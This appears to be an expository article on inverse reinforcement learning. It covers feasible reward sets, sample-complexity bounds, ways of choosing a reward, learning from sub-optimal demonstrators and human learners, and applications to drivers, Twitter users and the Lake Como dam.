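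The S0 example shows why both directions are necessary. With rewards between 0 and 1, the true set is the half of the unit square where A1 earns at least as much as A2. If a learner returned the whole square, it would include every true reward, so the first part would be zero. But the square also contains (0, 1), whose nearest true reward is (0.5, 0.5), so the Hausdorff distance would be 0.5.

The 2023 paper considers an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps $H$ without discounting, with rewards between −1 and 1 that may change from step to step. Metelli and colleagues proved that for any algorithm that gets within $\epsilon$ of the true set with probability at least $1-\delta$, there is a problem on which it needs a number of samples of order at least

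$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

Their proof constructs environments that are hard to learn. In one family, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one that is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. The expert never takes that action. A reward function that makes the good state more valuable must therefore give the action a lower immediate reward, and the learner has to find out which action it is.

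The agent stays in the good or bad state until the end, so a longer horizon makes smaller differences in probability matter, down to roughly $\epsilon/H$. Detecting a difference of that size takes about $H^2/\epsilon^2$ samples, and the unusual action could be at any of $S \times A \times H$ combinations of state, action and step, so the total is $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$. The extra factor of $S$ comes from a second family of environments, in which an action can lead to many different states and the learner has to estimate the whole distribution over next states.

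Uniform sampling has an upper bound of the same order as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, so in the worst case no other way of choosing queries can improve on its rate of growth by more than those factors.

However, the matching bounds still differ by large constants. For a problem with 20 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the lower bound, with the constants in the theorem, is about 390,000 samples, or roughly 250 for each combination of state, action and step. The guarantee for uniform sampling requires about 1.4 × 10¹¹ samples, or 88 million per combination, which is some 360,000 times as many. The bounds therefore show how the number of samples grows, but are little help in predicting how many a problem of this size would need.

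The theorem behind the lower figure is stated for horizons of 12 steps or more, but the proof in the appendix covers the part that grows with $S$ only for horizons of at least 131. The other part alone gives about 144,000 samples here.

These theorems also take the expert's policy as known, so all the samples go towards learning how the environment works.

### When a small error moves the set a long way

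Estimating the set works only if a small error in the transition model changes the set only slightly. Metelli and colleagues proved that this holds when rewards can depend freely on the state, action and time step, but can fail when rewards depend only on the state.

In their counterexample, the expert takes an action that leads to state $s_+$ with probability slightly above one half, and otherwise to $s_-$. The alternative leads to each with probability one half. Because the reward doesn't depend on the action, both actions earn the same immediate reward, and the expert's choice makes sense only if $s_+$ is worth at least as much as $s_-$. But if the learner estimates the first probability as slightly below one half, the same choice implies that $s_-$ is worth at least as much as $s_+$.

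A reward of 1 in $s_+$ and −1 in $s_-$ fits the true environment. The nearest reward that fits the estimated environment is zero in both states, which is a distance of 1 away. A smaller estimation error does not reduce that distance as long as the estimate stays on the wrong side of one half. If rewards could depend on actions, a tiny bonus for the expert's action would compensate for the error.

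All the 2021 experiments used state-only rewards. The counterexample doesn't discredit those experiments, because they still gave good results and it needs two actions with almost identical consequences. But the continuity guarantee does not cover state-only rewards, which are a natural way to describe many goals, such as being at the station. Metelli and colleagues found similar jumps for rewards that cannot change over time and for rewards that must separate the best action from the others by a fixed margin.

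### Which reward to use

An algorithm must still select one reward for a machine to act on, and the 2023 paper left open how a guarantee about the whole set of rewards relates to the selected one. Metelli took up this problem in 2025 with Lazzati, joined by Mutti on one paper, but without Restelli.

Lazzati and colleagues pointed out that no program can output an infinite set, and proposed checking individual rewards instead. Their reward compatibility score is the same shortfall in return that served earlier as a global check on the 2017 algorithm's reward. Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over a cake. A reward function that gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1 is not feasible, and neither is one that gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. But the first has a shortfall of only 0.01 and the second a shortfall of 1, so the first describes the expert much better. The user sets a threshold for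 the shortfall, and the algorithm accepts or rejects each reward accordingly.

The score also extends to large state spaces and offline data. Lazzati and colleagues proved that in large state spaces, estimating the feasible set can require at least one expert query per state, even when the environment has a simple linear structure. The amount of data needed to estimate compatibility depends instead on the number of features. For offline data, where the learner has only a fixed dataset, they developed a more conservative version of the score that accounts for what the data leave out.

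Compatibility does not distinguish between rewards that fit perfectly, though. The rewards (1, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0, 0) all have a shortfall of zero. The score also depends on scale, because dividing the bad muffin reward by 100 cuts its shortfall to 0.01 without changing the preferences it describes.

A second answer, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025) proposed in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, is to choose whatever minimizes the largest loss over all the rewards in the feasible set. In their simulation, a learner used six pieces of feedback to estimate how strongly a person preferred one driving policy to another. The rewards that fit the feedback gave values between −0.62 and 1.02, and the true value was 0.39. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be off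 by about 1.64.

However, a cautious learner can make odd choices that depend on reward bounds not learned from the expert. In the second S0 environment, suppose the learner must either take A1 or repeat A2 forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it could lose up to 9 by taking A1 and at most 1 by repeating A2, so the robust choice is A2, which the expert never took. If rewards can go down to −1, it could lose up to 11 by repeating A2, and A1 becomes the robust choice.

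A third answer is to average rewards from the feasible set. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) noted the same difficulty with bounds and looked for a bounded part of the set that does not favor some expert policies over others. They then computed its centroid, the average of the rewards in it. For a deterministic expert, in every state the expert visited, the rescaled centroid assigns 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action.

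In the second S0 environment, the best action under this reward is A1. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid where the arrow actions worked in reverse, the reward produced policies that tended to repeat the expert's actions. Averaging over every reward that fits the expert's behavior therefore gives something close to imitation.

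## Learning from imperfect demonstrators and real people

An optimal expert's behavior does not show how bad the avoided actions were. Someone who takes one of those actions and still does nearly as well supplies part of that information. For example, if a test driver brakes later than a professional and finishes just behind, braking late can't be much worse than braking when the professional does.

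Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a constraint on the reward. Their paper, *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is the published version of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*.

### A limit on how bad the avoided actions can be

The learner observes one optimal expert and one or more sub-optimal experts, each of whom falls short of the optimum by at most a known amount $\xi$. A feasible reward must make the optimal expert's policy $\pi_E$ optimal. It must also satisfy, for every sub-optimal expert $i$ and every state $s$,

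$$V^{\pi_E}_r(s) - V^{\pi_i}_r(s) \le \xi_i$$

In the explicit formula for the feasible set, $\zeta$ is the penalty on actions that the optimal expert never takes. Poiani and colleagues showed that the new condition limits the total penalty that a sub-optimal expert can incur:

$$\sum_{s'} d_i(s' \mid s) \sum_{a:\,\pi_E(a \mid s')=0} \pi_i(a \mid s')\,\zeta(s',a) \;\le\; \xi_i$$

Here $d_i(s' \mid s)$ is the expected discounted number of times that expert $i$ visits state $s'$ after starting in $s$.

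This helps only if the sub-optimal expert behaves differently from the optimal one, since the sum leaves out actions that neither of them takes. The bound also has to be small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can fall short by more than 10, so a bound of 10 does not rule out any reward functions.

In the S0 example, suppose a second person always picks A2 and loses at most 0.5 by doing so. The reward for A1 can then be at most 0.5 higher than the reward for A2. This removes (1, 0) from the feasible set but keeps (1, 0.9). With rewards between 0 and 1, it removes a quarter of the set. If the second person picked A2 only one time in ten, the same limit on the loss would allow a gap of up to 5, so it would remove nothing.

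The constraint can determine the best action in a new environment, but only if the scale of the rewards is fixed. In the second S0 environment, where the agent can repeat A2 forever, doing so is best whenever A2's reward is more than a tenth of A1's. If A1's reward is 1, every reward function that satisfies the constraint gives A2 at least 0.5, so repeating A2 is best under all of them. If A1's reward is unknown, (0.5, 0) also satisfies the constraint, and A1 is best under it. The zero reward function satisfies any bound, because no demonstrator is suboptimal under it.

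A bound that is too small can exclude the true reward. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0), so the second person loses 1. A bound of 0.5 excludes it, and if A1 is worth 1, all the remaining rewards lead to the wrong choice. More demonstrations would not reveal the mistake, because some rewards would still satisfy every condition.

It is also unclear where the bound would come from. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing company that employs professionals, test drivers and young talents. The bound $\xi$ has to be in units of the unknown reward, so a gap in lap times measures the shortfall only if lap time is all the drivers care about, and not, say, tire wear or the risk of a crash.

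Even a correct bound only limits how bad an action can be, so it cannot show that an action is dangerous. That would be the most important thing for a machine to learn about the actions people avoid.

The extra demonstrators also add to the sample complexity. Each query to the generative model now returns an action from every demonstrator. Poiani and colleagues proved that the problem is at least as hard as with a single expert, which in the worst case takes a number of queries of order at least

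$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+S\right)$$

Some problems also require at least

$$\frac{q^2\, S \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\, \pi_{\min}}, \qquad q = \frac{\max_i \xi_i}{\pi_{\min}} < 1$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the sub-optimal experts play their actions. Rare actions are expensive because the learner has to see them to know that anyone takes them. Ignoring constants, with 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the second figure exceeds the first only if $\pi_{\min}$ is below 1 in 400. Uniform sampling matches these bounds up to logarithmic factors when no $\xi_i$ is larger than $\pi_{\min}$.

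### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

In many real datasets, no demonstrator is optimal. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues extended the approach to this case. They set an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal and keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit, so adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of rewards. They also require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all states and actions. This fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward, but still allows a constant reward.

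Without an optimal expert, demonstrations may not show which action is better. In the S0 example with rewards between 0 and 1, suppose one person picks A1, another picks A2, and each gets at most 0.5 less than the best action would give. The two rewards then differ by at most 0.5, but either action could be the better one.

Kim and colleagues proved that the set can still shrink to rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal, or nearly so, under either of two conditions:

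- **Closeness.** Some weighted average of the demonstrators visits states and actions about as often as the optimal agent would, and its declared shortfall is small.
- **Coverage.** For every seriously wrong reward, there is a demonstrator whose limit excludes it. This requires tight limits, meaning that the demonstrator's shortfall under a correct reward is close to the declared maximum.

The coverage condition doesn't require any demonstrator to perform well overall. A person who knows one useful shortcut can rule out rewards under which taking it would be a serious mistake, even if they miss every other one.

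Both results assume that the declared limits exclude none of the target rewards. The conditions also refer to optimal behavior that the learner never observes, so the learner cannot check them from the demonstrations alone.

The first experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the route to a goal. In one case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. Kim and colleagues measured the gap, under the recovered reward, between the truly optimal policy's return and the best possible return, averaged over 20 random maps.

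| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 demonstrator | Shortfall with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method barely improved in the second case. It tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored most portals.

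The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. The test measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with at most a single mistake. A constant reward would get 0.5. The feasible-set method rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, so it usually scored the flawed answer higher.

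These results support the coverage condition, but the simulated demonstrators suited it unusually well. Each failed because it lacked particular skills, and together they had every skill, whereas real people may all share the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That seems sensible, but the guarantees no longer apply if the tightened limits exclude the true reward. They also let users add known performance gaps between demonstrators. In the S0 example, knowing that the person who picks A2 does at least 0.2 worse would remove both (1, 0.9) and (0, 0), whereas an upper limit can never remove both.

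### Watching someone learn

A beginner's mistakes can be informative even when nobody knows how bad they are. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations an expert would avoid. An observer can watch in which direction the driver's behavior changes afterwards.

Their algorithm assumes that the learner changes its policy parameters in the direction that increases its return:

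$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t\, \nabla_\theta \psi(\theta_t)\, \omega$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, $\omega$ contains the reward weights, and $\nabla_\theta \psi$ measures how the long-run total of each reward feature changes with each parameter. The observer looks for the weights that best predict the changes. If the learning rates are known, this is an ordinary least-squares problem.

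Take the earlier driving example, with weights of 0.6 on progress and 0.4 on comfort, and suppose a learner is still driving too slowly. At first, going faster increases progress at a rate of 2 and reduces comfort at a rate of 1. Later, the rates are 2 and 2. With a learning rate of 1, the driver's speed parameter rises by 0.8 and then by 0.4. The two steps give two equations:

$$2\omega_1 - \omega_2 = 0.8, \qquad 2\omega_1 - 2\omega_2 = 0.4$$

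The only solution is weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The expert's zero gradient gave only the ratio between the weights, but the learner's steps also determine their scale. If the learning rate is unknown, the scale can't be determined, because doubling the weights and halving the learning rate gives the same steps. The practical version of the algorithm has to estimate the weights and the learning rate, along with the policies.

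Ramponi and colleagues also proved that errors in estimating the gradients can bias the weights, and that observing more learning steps does not remove this bias, though they saw no such effect in their experiments. The bigger question is whether people learn by gradient ascent. The paper cites some evidence that human learning resembles it, but if someone picked up a bad habit, the algorithm would infer a preference for it.

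### Drivers, Twitter users and a dam operator

Real datasets often mix people with different aims. In *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (2020), Ramponi, Likmeta, Restelli and colleagues developed a method for such data. It alternates between estimating which people share a reward and estimating the weights of each shared reward, using the zero-gradient condition. It needs only recorded behavior, not a simulator or model of the environment.

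In 2021, Restelli's group published three applications. In each, the researchers chose three candidate objectives, and the algorithm found non-negative weights for them that sum to one.

- **Highway driving.** Ten people drove on a simulated three-lane highway for about five and a half hours in total. The objectives were to use the right lane when it was free, avoid lane changes, and keep clear of the car in front. The last also stood for speed, because the simulator slowed the car when it got too close.
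- **Twitter.** The data covered 14 accounts and 468,304 tweets by them and the accounts they followed, from November 2018 to January 2019. The objectives concerned the popularity of the posts a user retweeted, the number of recent retweets, and the time between them.
- **Lake Como.** Daily records from 1946 to 2010 showed how much water the dam's operator released. The objectives were to meet demand downstream, prevent floods, and limit the risk of drought. A variation of the method looked for years in which the operator's priorities changed.

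| Case | People or period | Main weights |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 drivers | Right lane 0.76, distance 0.24 |
| Highway | 5 drivers | Distance 0.91, right lane 0.09 |
| Highway | 1 driver | Right lane 1.00 |
| Highway | 1 driver | Few lane changes 0.81, right lane 0.19 |
| Twitter | 4 accounts | Popularity 0.56, retweet time 0.44 |
| Twitter | 6 accounts | Retweet time 0.65, number of retweets 0.19, popularity 0.16 |
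| Twitter | 4 accounts | Popularity 0.78, retweet time 0.19 |
| Lake Como | 1946–2010 as a whole | Floods 0.47, demand 0.34, drought 0.19 |
| Lake Como | 1960–1988 | Demand 0.47, floods 0.33 |
| Lake Como | 1989–2002 | Floods 0.94 |
| Lake Como | 2003–2010 | Drought 0.59, demand 0.41 |

Nobody knows the true weights in these cases, so the researchers looked for indirect confirmation. For the highway, they scored each driver under each recovered reward and found that drivers did better under their own group's reward than drivers from other groups did. This result is encouraging but partly circular, since the algorithm had grouped the drivers by which reward best explained each one.

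The Twitter result has somewhat better support. The researchers inspected the third group of accounts and found mostly companies, bots and recruiters, although the algorithm had not used that information. But the data did not record which tweets people saw, so the researchers assumed that a user saw each available tweet with probability 0.01. Some of the posts that users seemed to ignore may never have reached them.

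The Lake Como weights fit the lake's history. The highest flood on record came in 1987, and the summers of 2003, 2005 and 2006 brought extreme droughts. A separate analysis found that the operator had sacrificed water supply to control floods well, which agrees with the weights for the whole period. But that analysis shows what the operator achieved, which may differ from what the operator intended. The researchers preferred a division into five periods partly because it was the easiest to interpret, and they could not explain why the change after the flood began in 1989 rather than 1988.

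They warn that, in their experience, a poor choice of objectives usually produces extreme weights, with everything on one feature. In their own table, one driver has a weight of 1.00 on the right lane, and the operator has 0.94 on floods for 14 years. These people may have been single-minded, or the list of objectives may have been wrong.

Researchers could run more convincing tests by asking the drivers about their priorities, comparing the dam's weights with the operator's written instructions, or using the weights to predict behavior under conditions not in the data.

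### Separating aims from errors

Five of the ten drivers rarely used the right lane, and the algorithm inferred that they cared mainly about speed and distance. That may be true, but a driver who wants to keep right and often doesn't notice that the lane is free would produce similar data.

This is the main objection to learning what people want from what they do. Random slips tend to average out over many observations, but systematic errors don't. In the S0 example, at least three explanations fit a person who always picks A1:

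- The person chooses well and prefers A1.
- The person chooses badly, always taking the worse action, and would be better off with A2.
- The person picks A1 out of habit and has no preference.

The first two imply opposite rewards, yet they always predict the same choices. The second sounds absurd, but the behavior does not rule it out. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to solve this problem. In the S0 example, "takes the worse action and prefers A2" is hardly more complicated than "takes the better action and prefers A1".

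Restelli's group acknowledged a version of the problem in the 2021 applications. They wrote that an observer who knows nothing about the reward cannot detect that an expert is sub-optimal, because any consistent behavior is optimal under some reward. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features helps only partly. If no weights bring the gradient to zero, the expert may be sub-optimal, or a feature may be missing.

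Mistaken beliefs cause the same problem. A person might take a dangerous road because they don't mind danger or because they think the road is safe. Rawat and Rust explain that choices depend on rewards, beliefs and the discount factor, and that behavior alone cannot separate them. With 100 states and 4 actions, a policy contains 300 independent numbers, while a person's beliefs about where each action leads could contain 39,600. Economists often solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Restelli and his colleagues implicitly make the same assumption in their theorems when they use the environment's actual transition probabilities to explain the expert's choices.

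### How far extra information can help

Knowing a bound on how much a person loses through errors partly addresses this problem, because it doesn't require a theory of which errors people make. If we know that the person who picks A1 loses at most 0.5, we can exclude the reward (0, 1), under which that person would lose 1. The bound excludes only rewards that would make the choice a large mistake, so (0.4, 0.5) remains possible. We also need evidence from outside the demonstrations to justify the bound.

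Another reply is to observe people in several environments. If the expert also picks A1 in the second S0 environment, A2 must be worth no more than a tenth of A1. This excludes (1, 0.9) without requiring a bound in units of reward, because the person has to trade one reward against another in the new environment.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is enough. They assumed that experts choose actions randomly in the way maximum-entropy methods assume, so each expert's policy determines the reward except for one unknown value per state. Two experts with the same reward in different environments give two expressions for that reward, and equating these gives a system of linear equations. With 100 states there are 200 unknown values, and the reward is determined up to an added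 constant exactly when the system has rank 199. Even at a lower rank, the observations may be enough to find the best policy in a third environment.

The same paper proves that no number of experts can identify the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Weather and stock prices are typical examples, and the inflow to Lake Como comes close. The method also requires the experts to share a reward, but the highway study found four different rewards among ten drivers. Finally, the method uses how often a person makes each choice to measure how much they prefer it, so a systematic error would make it recover the wrong reward.

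Researchers can also study errors in tasks where the aim is already known. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis players in which the reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Because the reward was known, economists could infer what the servers believed about their chances when they served in each direction. A learner might use such findings to correct for the same mistakes in tasks where the aim is unknown. That would require people to make the same mistakes in both tasks, but a player who misjudges the odds of a serve may judge the risks of driving quite well.
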